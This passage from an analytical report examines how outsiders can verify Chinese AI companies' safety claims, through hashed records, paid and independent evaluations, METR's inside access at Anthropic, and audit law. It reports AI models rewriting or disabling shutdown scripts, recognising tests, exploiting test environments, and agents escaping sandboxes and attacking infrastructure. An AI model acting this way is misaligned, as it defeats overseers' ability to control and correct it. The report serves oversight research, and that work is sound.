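It is also unclear which model could break the ciphers. Ma reports that M4 broke them during evaluations and training, but CoinLab's *MiniMax weakens M4 cyber skills, keeps cipher-cracking MIM internal* (2026) attributes this to a separate model called MIM. MiniMax says it trained specialist models in 28 domains for M4 and merged them, so MIM could be a specialist left out of the merge, though this is only a guess. If CoinLab is right, even the unrestricted M4 might fail to reproduce the result.

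MiniMax could prove a practical break of an encryption scheme without releasing the model or explaining its method. A cryptographer would encrypt a secret message with the scheme and send MiniMax the result. If MiniMax sent back the decrypted message, the cryptographer could confirm the break in seconds. This wouldn't work for a theoretical break, such as one that reduces the time needed to find a key from trillions of years to billions.

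A company can publish the software flaws its model found. Z.ai has a site for flaws found by its GLM models, and it reports more than 2,400 such flaws.

#### The companies' reasons

The stated reasons for these controls are hard to verify, because the companies may also be preparing for new rules. Cheung and Wang (2026) argued in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that China was moving towards free release of basic capabilities, security reviews for frontier capabilities, and domestic-only use of the most sensitive ones. In October, a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws.

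MiniMax's decision to reserve capabilities for Chinese institutions closely fits the draft export rules. Moonshot reduced hacking ability for Chinese users as well, which looks more like a safety measure. But a company can't publish weights only inside China, so Moonshot might have reduced the ability for everyone to comply with export rules. Readers could test these explanations by checking whether the companies keep their limits if the final rules are weaker than the draft.

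### What outsiders cannot see

The public can't tell from a model card how carefully DeepSeek's ethics committee reviewed a release. A record of approvals alone wouldn't show whether the committee has any influence, because it might have received only safe models. Records of releases it refused or placed conditions on would be better evidence. DeepSeek could publish annual counts of both without describing its unreleased models.

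ChinaTechNews reports that DeepSeek strictly separates its test and release teams. This is also hard to verify, because two teams can be separate on an organisation chart while the same executive decides bonuses and promotions for both. To judge the teams' independence, an outsider would need to know who can overrule the testers and what happened the last time they objected to a release.

A company may use a model internally for months before releasing it. DeepSeek says its policy covers a model's whole life cycle, but the tiers 程 describes set conditions only for hosted services and published weights. MiniMax reports that M4 attacked the company's own infrastructure during evaluation and training, before any release rule would have applied.

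DeepSeek says it protects its models and infrastructure against unauthorised access and theft of the weights. This security matters most for models awaiting a release decision and for versions a company chose not to publish, such as Moonshot's unrestricted K3.1 Pro, because theft doesn't matter much once the weights are public. Outsiders can't legally test this protection without permission, and a company may never notice that someone has copied its weights.

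### Indirect evidence about internal practice

Incident reports can reveal failures that a company would prefer to hide, especially when they harm someone else. In summer 2026, OpenAI's evaluation agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face could investigate the breach itself. A company can keep an escape secret if it affects only the company's own servers, like the one MiniMax described.

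Incidents at Chinese companies have exposed weak controls. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz reported finding a DeepSeek database open to anyone on the internet, containing chat histories and secret keys. In October 2024, ByteDance said it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with the training of an AI model, which suggests that a junior employee could alter at least some training runs. Both companies may have tightened their controls since then. A company with no known incidents may have good security or may be better at hiding them.

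Staff accounts are more useful when the company or a document confirms them. The leaked email about ByteDance's new safety department is fairly good evidence because ByteDance confirmed the news the same day. Unnamed sources said in 2025 that DeepSeek had evaluated severe risks, but this is much weaker evidence because the company never confirmed it. Current employees may want to protect the company and former ones may hold a grudge, so two independent accounts that agree are much stronger evidence than one.

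ByteDance's search for ten safety researchers suggests that it intends to build a real team, but a job advertisement doesn't show that anyone took the job. Readers can check whether an advertisement mentions testing before release and who the researcher would report to.

Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Z.ai and MiniMax all trade on the Hong Kong stock exchange and have to report to investors. False statements in those reports can have legal consequences, so a safety claim there deserves more weight than the same claim in a launch post. The story of M4's attack on MiniMax's infrastructure will be more credible if the company's next annual report describes it, but an omission would prove little, because MiniMax may decide that the incident doesn't matter to investors. DeepSeek is privately held and doesn't publish such reports.

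None of the safety documents identified for the nine companies is a whistleblower policy covering AI risks. Listed companies usually have a channel for reporting fraud or corruption, but an employee who sees a manager skip a test for biological risks may not know whether the channel covers it. DeepSeek accepts feedback through a public contact channel, but press accounts of its policy don't mention protection for staff who use that channel. Without such protection, a lack of employee complaints is poor evidence that the company keeps its promises.

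### Records that outsiders can check later

A company can keep a record private now and still let others check later that it hasn't changed. To do this, it publishes a cryptographic hash of the record, the same kind of short code that can fix the contents of a training corpus. For a committee decision, the process would be:

1. DeepSeek writes down the test results, the safety margin, each member's vote and the reasons.
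2. It adds a long random number to the record and computes a hash of the two together.
3. It publishes the hash before releasing the weights, somewhere it can't change the date, such as a newspaper or a public timestamping service.
4. Later, it gives the record and the random number to an auditor, a court or the public. Anyone who has both can recompute the hash and compare it with the published one.

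Without the random number, an outsider could guess a record such as "approved, seven votes to none" by computing the hash of every likely result and seeing which one matched.

A match would prove that this record existed when DeepSeek published the hash and hasn't changed since. That would support the words "before release" in a company's claim, but it wouldn't prove that the record is true, because DeepSeek could publish a valid hash of minutes for a meeting it invented.

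A company could also prepare two records, one approving the release and one rejecting it, publish both hashes and later reveal whichever record suited it. To prevent this, DeepSeek could commit to exactly one hash per decision and print it in the model card. It could also include the previous record's hash in each new record. If DeepSeek removed or changed an old record, the hashes after it would no longer match.

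Hashes can also connect a test to a particular model. If the record includes a hash of the weight files, anyone who downloads the model can check that DeepSeek tested the same files it released. Z.ai could have published such a hash for GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A match two weeks later would have shown that the safety evaluation hadn't led Z.ai to change the weights. A mismatch would have been harder to interpret, because even a trivial change to a file produces a different hash.

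A hash doesn't force a company to reveal anything. DeepSeek could refuse to open the record or say that it had lost the random number. Until someone opens the record, nobody can tell whether it is real or meaningless text. To make this harder, DeepSeek could give a sealed copy to an independent law firm on the day it publishes the hash, with written instructions about who may open it and when.

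## Evaluators and auditors working with the company's consent

A published hash is useful only if someone eventually reads the record behind it, and an outsider usually needs the company's permission to do that. Two evaluations from November 2026 show how much access companies have allowed so far. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI to assess V4 Pro 0813, and Concordia AI tested the model only through an API. Anthropic gave METR eleven weeks of access to its internal data, then removed most of the best evidence from METR's published report.

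### Concordia AI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813

DeepSeek launched the model on 13 August 2026, and Concordia AI published an 84-page assessment of it in late November. The assessment includes 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026): 16 of what the model can do, 13 of how it tends to behave, and 7 of how well it resists attacks. DeepSeek's policy, published a week later, divides testing in much the same way.

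Concordia AI tested the model with and without guardrails and compared it with its April predecessor, V4 Pro 0424, and with Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | Main findings for V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit software flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
| Biology | Beats human baselines on selected benchmarks and may make some laboratory tasks easier to learn |
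| Chemistry | Knows a lot, but isn't the strongest model tested in advanced reasoning or knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids persuasion on harmful topics more often than before, but clearly less often than the other models |
| Loss of control | Has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long; rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them |

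Le Monde Informatique adds that the model struggles with complex attacks that take many steps over a long period. The biology results also don't establish that the model could help with every stage of developing a weapon.

The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. Under DeepSeek's policy it would probably be classed as L1, so DeepSeek could publish its weights without asking the ethics committee. But adaptive attacks cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points, and Concordia AI warns that lower dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk in use.

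Guardrails offset some of this loss, but readers can't work out how much because Concordia AI's summary doesn't match the falls with the gains in each area. The weakness is probably real. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, notes that the American research group FAR.AI had earlier called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle, although FAR.AI may have tested the April version.

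The summary doesn't give the number of cases behind the shutdown figures either. If Concordia AI ran 25 cases with guardrails and 25 without, the 95% confidence interval for the 28-point difference would be about 5 to 51 points. With 100 cases each, it would be about 16 to 40 points. Guardrails therefore probably reduced this behaviour even if the tests were small, but readers can't tell how precise the 28-point figure is without knowing the number of cases.

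#### Evaluation awareness and shortcuts

Concordia AI checked the test logs for signs that the model had recognised a test, refused a task meant to measure its ability, or reached an answer by an unintended route. It often found signs of recognition on Shutdown-Resistance and on Agentic-Misalignment, a benchmark that puts a model in a workplace story where harmful behaviour would serve its goals. The warning about test recognition therefore applies directly to shutdown results like the 40% figure.

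The figure could be too low if the model behaved well to pass the test, or too high if it treated the shutdown script as part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. Concordia AI could reduce this uncertainty by comparing runs in which the model mentioned a test with runs in which it didn't.

The model also tended to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving problems normally. Concordia AI found few exact shortcuts, so this may not have raised the scores much. In ordinary use, however, an agent with the same habit might bypass a company's access controls to finish a job faster.

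### How independent was Concordia AI?

The most obvious reason to doubt the evaluation is that DeepSeek paid for it. The fee didn't depend on the results, but Concordia AI is a consultancy, and a company that dislikes one report can hire someone else for the next. Financial auditors face the same pressure because the companies they audit pay them.

Concordia AI did much better on design and publication, because it says DeepSeek had no control over either. According to Stan, DeepSeek did not respond to the *South China Morning Post*'s request for comment, so this account of the terms comes only from Concordia AI. Publishing the relevant contract clauses would let readers check it.

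Concordia AI's evaluation was weakest on access. It worked only through the API, so it could not retrain the model, read DeepSeek's internal test logs or ask who had approved the release. The fall of 40 to 65 points came from prompts alone, and someone who retrained the downloaded weights might cause a larger one. Concordia AI's own guidance for open-weight models recommends simulating that kind of tampering. API testing also can't confirm that the hosted model was identical to the downloadable weights.

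Concordia AI also wrote, with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the framework from which DeepSeek's policy takes its red lines, and the evaluation covers the same five risk areas. If the framework leaves out an important risk, the policy and the evaluation are both likely to miss it. Concordia AI benefits when a well-known company adopts its framework, and it worked on the open-weight guidance with Z.ai, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the comparison models. People who write standards are often well qualified to test against them, but a second evaluator with a different list of risks would be a useful check.

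#### An evaluation without DeepSeek's help

In October 2026, Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University, published 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a smaller DeepSeek model. It used the public API, and DeepSeek gave it no funding, free computing or private access, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026).

Fangcun AI found that the model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests when warned that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when told explicitly to allow it. The 39% is close to Concordia AI's 40%, but the models and tests differed, so this may be a coincidence. Both groups also reported that the model they tested improved on earlier DeepSeek models but had serious weaknesses, and both warned that it often seemed to recognise the tests. Their agreement on these points is weak evidence that DeepSeek's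 money didn't make Concordia AI's report more favourable.

An evaluator that takes no money from DeepSeek can still have other commercial ties. In November, Fangcun AI and another safety firm, Alice, tested the Hy4 model for Tencent, a DeepSeek competitor. Stan reports that they did so before Tencent released the model. Testing before release is valuable because testers can still influence the release, but it usually requires the company's consent because nobody else has the model yet.

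AsiaOne says that Fangcun AI's testing ran from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek didn't release V4.1 Flash-1017 until the 17th. Tests before then may have covered the older models used for comparison. If they didn't, some of the results could be for a different version.

### What METR learned inside Anthropic

METR set out to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Faster development leaves less time to find and fix dangerous behaviour. The speedup is hard to measure from outside because the evidence is in unreleased models, staff time and computing records.

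According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

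METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It estimated that Anthropic's combined benchmark index was growing at 1.9 times its former pace (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The difference may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

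Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that progress had jumped once but was otherwise no faster than before. The private scores of unreleased models make that argument much harder to defend. Outsiders would have missed this if they had run only black-box tests on the public models, however well they ran them.

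METR was also able to compare the private and public versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In public, Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant but still less than double. In private, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, though it considered a value above two plausible. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. "Less than two" was accurate for that indicator, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

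That difference affected a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Checking DeepSeek's tiers also requires inside access. If a private score placed a DeepSeek model just below L3, an auditor who saw the score and its margin of error could question the tier, while readers of the model card would see only a summary.

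Evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill can still criticise it in public. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's previous report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. METR objected to a staff survey's sample size, wording and level of detail. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied the survey questions, details of follow-up with participants, an internal review of the report and some results from its own monitoring. Most outsiders would have had only the survey's results.

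Evaluators with inside access can also test a company's internal controls. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring. METR says both exercises found new vulnerabilities. A similar test at DeepSeek or MiniMax could show whether the company would notice an agent escaping from a test environment.

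### What Anthropic still controlled

Anthropic could redact any non-public information in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

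METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and to say whether important findings depended on it. It used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see where the published argument has gaps, but they have to trust METR's reading of the missing evidence.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but the unpublished material is not conclusive. METR says that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

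The terms of access can also change between reports on the same company. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR's reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They published the review on 20 October, five days after Anthropic announced much broader access under different terms.

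Six METR staff now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis. But the company can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Those redactions could remove details that readers need to check the analysis.

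One remedy is for the evaluator to judge the redactions too. In its March review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) used the unredacted original and assessed the scope of the redactions as one of four criteria. An auditor of DeepSeek could likewise say whether each redaction protected a real secret or hid an embarrassing result.

| Question | Concordia AI and DeepSeek | Fangcun AI and DeepSeek | METR and Anthropic |
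|---|---|---|---|
| Did the company pay? | Yes, a fee fixed in advance | No | No, but it supplied free tokens |
| Who carried out the analysis? | Concordia AI | Fangcun AI | METR |
| What could the company do to the report? | Nothing, according to Concordia AI | No special role reported | Redact non-public information |
| What access did the evaluator have? | API | Public API | Internal data and about fifteen interviews |
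| Could it check internal decisions? | No | No | Partly |

Concordia AI had more control over its published report than METR did, but METR had far better access, and a strong audit needs both. In an audit of DeepSeek, the auditor would compare the hash of the tested model with that of the released files, read the committee's decisions in date order, and choose which test logs to inspect. DeepSeek could remove attack details from the published version but should not be able to remove the finding that a test was missing.

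METR can refuse fees because it has donors. It said in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. An evaluator without such donors may have to charge the companies it tests. Several companies could instead pay into a common fund that chooses the evaluator for each model, so that no company could punish an evaluator for a critical report by hiring a different one.

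### Levels of assurance and qualified evaluators

Accountants distinguish between two levels of assurance. In a limited review, they carry out fewer checks and report only that they found no sign of a serious error. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects. AI evaluators could use the same distinction, because "We found no evidence that DeepSeek skipped the biological tests" is a much weaker statement than "DeepSeek completed the biological tests on the released model".

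AVERI, an American non-profit that promotes AI auditing, proposed four AI Assurance Levels in January 2026. At the lowest level, auditors have limited time and access and trust much of what the company tells them. At the highest, they check continuously and use methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them, so that governments could rely on the results in a treaty. Concordia AI's evaluation would be near the bottom of this scale. METR's work at Anthropic would be higher, but it was temporary and relied on the company's cooperation, so it would still be well short of the top.

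Readers would know from a level how much an auditor could see, which they can't know from the word "audited". A company could still advertise a high level while giving the auditor a narrow question. For example, an audit might prove beyond doubt that DeepSeek's committee had seven members without showing that the committee ever read a test result. The audit report therefore needs to state the exact claim the auditor checked next to the level.

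In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" before the science is ready. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could prove or disprove. An older METR post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, says that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything.

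This objection is much stronger for some claims than for others. An auditor can confirm that DeepSeek ran a particular shutdown test on 10 August and recorded a 40% failure rate (an invented example), but can't certify that DeepSeek V4 Pro would never resist shutdown. Audits of Chinese companies could start with dates, versions, scores and approvals, while judgements about overall risk rest on published evidence that other experts can dispute.

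#### Who counts as qualified?

The European Union is working on requirements for evaluators. Its Code of Practice commits signatories to using qualified, independent external evaluators for models with systemic risk. Signatories are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they cannot find a suitable evaluator. Without agreed qualifications, a company could pick a weak evaluator, or reject good ones and then claim it found none suitable.

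In 2026, the European AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, invited Concordia AI and 19 other organisations to a workshop on evaluators' qualifications and independence. The selection criteria included experience in evaluating such models and thought leadership in AI governance. The invitation is some evidence of Concordia AI's expertise but little evidence of its independence from DeepSeek, and it isn't a licence. METR provides technical assistance to the same office, so both evaluators may influence the rules for their own profession.

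Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have expertise in testing frontier models, including how tests go wrong, and that they be independent, which rules out holding equity in the company. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability would be especially useful for Chinese open-weight models, because a foreign laboratory could rerun part of a domestic auditor's work.

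### Obstacles to foreign auditors in China

A foreign auditor seeking the kind of access METR has would face legal risks at DeepSeek that METR doesn't face in California. Several Chinese laws give a cautious company reasons to refuse a foreign audit, though Chinese law doesn't ban all such audits.

The first problem is getting data out of China. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, a company needs a government security assessment before it exports "important data". Rules from 2024 eased this by letting companies treat data as ordinary unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that it is important. But regulators count remote access from abroad as an export, so the rules still apply when an auditor abroad reads files stored on a server in China.

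Privacy law also applies to user conversations. The 2024 rules require a security assessment if a company exports the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive information about 10,000. An auditor checking how DeepSeek anonymises chats could stay below both limits by using a sample of a few thousand, although the company might still need a standard contract for the transfer.

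The Data Security Law also forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese government's approval. A private auditor is neither a court nor a law-enforcement body, but the company might still need approval if a foreign regulator ordered the audit and wanted the files.

Secrecy law is harder to plan around because its limits are vague. A 2024 revision of China's State Secrets Law added rules for "work secrets", which are less sensitive than state secrets but could still cause harm if they leaked. A company with government customers may hold both kinds. If its lawyers can't tell which logs are safe to show auditors, the easiest choice is to refuse access to all of them.

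The revised Counter-Espionage Law of 2023 also covers documents and data related to "national security and interests", even if they aren't state secrets. This could plausibly include results showing that a model can break into computer networks. The danger is greatest for individual employees. In March 2023, before the revision took effect, Chinese authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five local staff. An AI evaluator would have good reason to worry about sending people to collect hacking results. China's proposed export controls on AI tools for finding software flaws could make such results even harder to take abroad.

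Companies may also withhold risk information without being ordered to. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao report that Beijing's cautious approach leads companies to keep information about AI risks confidential. This could explain why DeepSeek reportedly evaluated severe risks in 2025 but published nothing. Confidentiality may also suit companies that would rather not publish bad results.

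American law also creates difficulties for evaluators. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu, now Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025. Exporters need a licence to send a listed company most goods, software and technology covered by US export rules. An American evaluator could still download GLM-5.3 and use published benchmarks, but might need a licence to give Z.ai private test software or detailed technical help. Receiving test results from Z.ai would be less of a legal problem.

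Companies would still have trade secrets to protect even if both governments removed these restrictions. Anthropic redacted evidence because it could help competitors, and DeepSeek has the same interest in protecting its training methods. Auditors can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for accessing public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but a company whose rivals use the same auditor would want to know how the auditor keeps each client's files separate.

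### Domestic auditors and shared protocols

Chinese auditors can avoid many of these problems by reading confidential material inside China. Concordia AI and Fangcun AI have relevant experience. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has published a method for testing frontier risks, and in February 2026 it updated *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* to version 1.5. But the laboratory is state-backed, and all three work under the same government as the companies. Foreign readers may doubt whether a domestic auditor could publish a finding that embarrassed the Chinese government.

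A shared protocol would let foreign evaluators check part of a domestic auditor's work:

1. Before testing, the Chinese and foreign evaluators agree on the tasks, settings, number of trials, grading rules and faults that would justify a rerun.
2. The Chinese auditor tests the model inside the company, reads the approval records, and publishes the scores with a hash of the weights and the test logs.
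3. After the company publishes the weights, the foreign evaluator downloads them, checks the hash and repeats a random selection of the tests.
4. Both sides publish their results, including any disagreement and anything the company redacted.

If the scores agree, readers have better reason to trust the Chinese auditor's competence and somewhat more reason to trust its private findings, such as whether the ethics committee saw the results before approving release. But an auditor could report the scores honestly and still misrepresent records that foreigners can't check. A second Chinese auditor, chosen without the company's involvement, would help verify those records.

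This approach depends on agreeing on details. Changing three settings greatly changed GLM-5.3's score in the Japanese institute's tests, so two laboratories that agreed only to "test hacking ability" could easily get contradictory results. Choosing the tests early also prevents selective reporting. NIST says CAISI fixed its overall set of benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro before seeing the results. The model did worse on some reasoning and agent tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own technical report.

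Chinese and Western experts already cooperate on more general principles. The steering committee for Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside Concordia AI's Brian Tse, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Its principles cover validation before deployment, resistance to attack, the ability to interrupt a system, and human oversight. A protocol could start from these principles, but evaluators would still have to turn "interruptibility" into specific shutdown tests and decide what counts as a failure.

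The United States and China have solved a similar problem in accounting. For years, China did not let the PCAOB, the body that oversees auditors of companies listed in the United States, fully inspect accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong. In 2020, Congress passed a law that could force Chinese companies off American stock exchanges. In 2022, the two governments reached an agreement, and American inspectors examined audit files of their own choosing in Hong Kong.

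AI companies could offer a similar reading room in Hong Kong or Singapore, where auditors could read approved records but not copy them. Moving the records there would still require permission under China's export rules. DeepSeek is also privately held, so no foreign government has as much leverage over it as American exchanges had over listed companies. The EU could gain some leverage by requiring a credible external evaluation before a high-risk Chinese model enters its market, but banning a model would do little to stop people from using weights that anyone can already download.

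The most practical arrangement for now is for a domestic auditor to have inside access and a foreign laboratory to repeat the public tests. DeepSeek could try this with its next model without waiting for an international agreement. It would need to show the auditor its internal logs and approval records, publish the contract's terms, and give up control over everything in the report except narrowly defined secrets.

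## How Chinese disclosures compare with Western frameworks

DeepSeek's policy has the same basic parts as the frameworks of the large American developers: a list of severe risks, a set of tiers and a body that approves the riskier releases. The American companies publish much more of the reasoning behind their decisions, and some laws now punish them for breaking their own rules. But readers also have to take the American companies' word for most of what they publish.

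### DeepSeek and three American frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December. The table combines version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, with the company's later *Frontier Governance Framework*. For Google DeepMind, the table uses version 3.0 of the Frontier Safety Framework, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates to September 2025. Google DeepMind may have changed some details since.

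| Feature | DeepSeek | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; loss of control; AI self-improvement | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; misalignment; automated AI research |
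| Form of threshold | Comparison with the strongest open-weight and closed models, plus red lines | Abilities described in words, with a few numbers for automated research | Abilities described in words, at "High" and "Critical" levels | Abilities described in words, with earlier alert thresholds |
| Open weights | Separate approval; tests without guardrails | Publishes no weights; aims to prevent theft | No separate tier | No separate tier; sets security levels for weights |
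| Who decides | Ethics committee, for L2 and L3 weights | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; sometimes the board and a trust | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | Internal councils; unclear which can stop a release |
| Outside review | Outside experts when necessary | Compulsory only for some Risk Reports; yearly check of procedures | Outside experts and testers | Some outside testing; no independent audit |
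| Publication of results | Model card with every general-purpose model | Risk Report every three to six months, plus system cards | System cards with major models | Model cards and some framework reports |
| Conditions for pausing | Can hold back a release; no reported pledge to pause development | Delays a highly capable model if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Halts development at "Critical" until it has set safeguards; may relax some requirements if a rival does not match them | Releases only after judging safeguards adequate |

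DeepSeek's list of risks includes hacking and manipulation, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold. Anthropic limits the policy to the catastrophic risks it considers most important and handles other dangers elsewhere. However, it does set a threshold for models that automate AI research, and its Risk Reports cover some models used only internally. DeepSeek counts self-improvement as a form of loss of control, according to 赵's *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (2026), but its published tiers apply to releases. A DeepSeek model could therefore speed up the company's own research for months without being assigned a tier.

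Like DeepSeek, some other developers set requirements by comparing their models with other companies' models. One developer's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) requires some protections against theft only for models at least as capable as an open-weight model already on the market. Anthropic also allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, the argument that a model adds little danger because other companies' models already pose similar risks.

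However, this argument has opposite effects on oversight at the two companies. At DeepSeek, a rival's stronger open-weight model can remove the need for the ethics committee's approval. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve a Risk Report, but if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic also promises to say when it thinks a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. DeepSeek could easily adopt a similar approval rule by sending the committee any model that is L1 only because of a rival's recent release.

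The American frameworks cover open weights in less detail, but OpenAI ran one test that DeepSeek's policy doesn't appear to require. Before it published the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it trained copies of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. This gave it some idea of what an attacker could do with the downloaded weights.

#### How much readers see

Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* shows how much reasoning a company can publish. It devotes more than 60 pages to the danger of a model acting against its operators, and divides the argument into eight numbered claims. Some are modest, such as the claim that catastrophic harm from a hidden, widespread fault in a model's goals is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The report also lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Critics can therefore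 challenge particular claims, though the public version omits some of the evidence.

It's unclear who at DeepSeek would read the internal record of an L3 model's safety margin. Anthropic promises to share its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and the policy protects them from retaliation. If an executive misrepresented a result, many people would be able to notice and report it.

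Anthropic's promise of outside review has a large gap. The company must arrange a full external review only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need. A heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model needs no review, though the trust can ask for one. The reviewer sees a nearly complete copy, may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and publishes an opinion on both the risks and the redactions. Anthropic also promises to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. This check resembles the audit that DeepSeek's committee records would need, but it doesn't cover whether the decisions were good.

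### The criticism of Western frameworks

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, gives Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta better grades than any Chinese company, but strongly criticizes their frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. OpenAI's leadership can override its Safety Advisory Group. At Google DeepMind, it's unclear which body could stop a release over executives' objections.

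Numbers would help, but they wouldn't settle every dispute. Anthropic's threshold for chemical and biological weapons depends on whether a model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, so two experts could easily disagree about the same test result. Its threshold for automated research is more exact. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Yet METR's estimates of a closely related speed-up at Anthropic varied widely with its assumptions, so a company and its critics could still disagree about whether progress had doubled.

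The index's reviewers are harshest about pledges to pause. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy committed it to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. Anthropic replaced this commitment in February 2026 and now argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. A critic in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that the earlier promise had clearly been unconditional, so making it depend on competitors was a massive change.

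Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only while it keeps a significant lead. Outsiders can hardly check that condition because it depends on unreleased models at several companies. The Future of Life Institute says OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Its reviewers call this a "moving goalpost" that has undermined safety frameworks generally.

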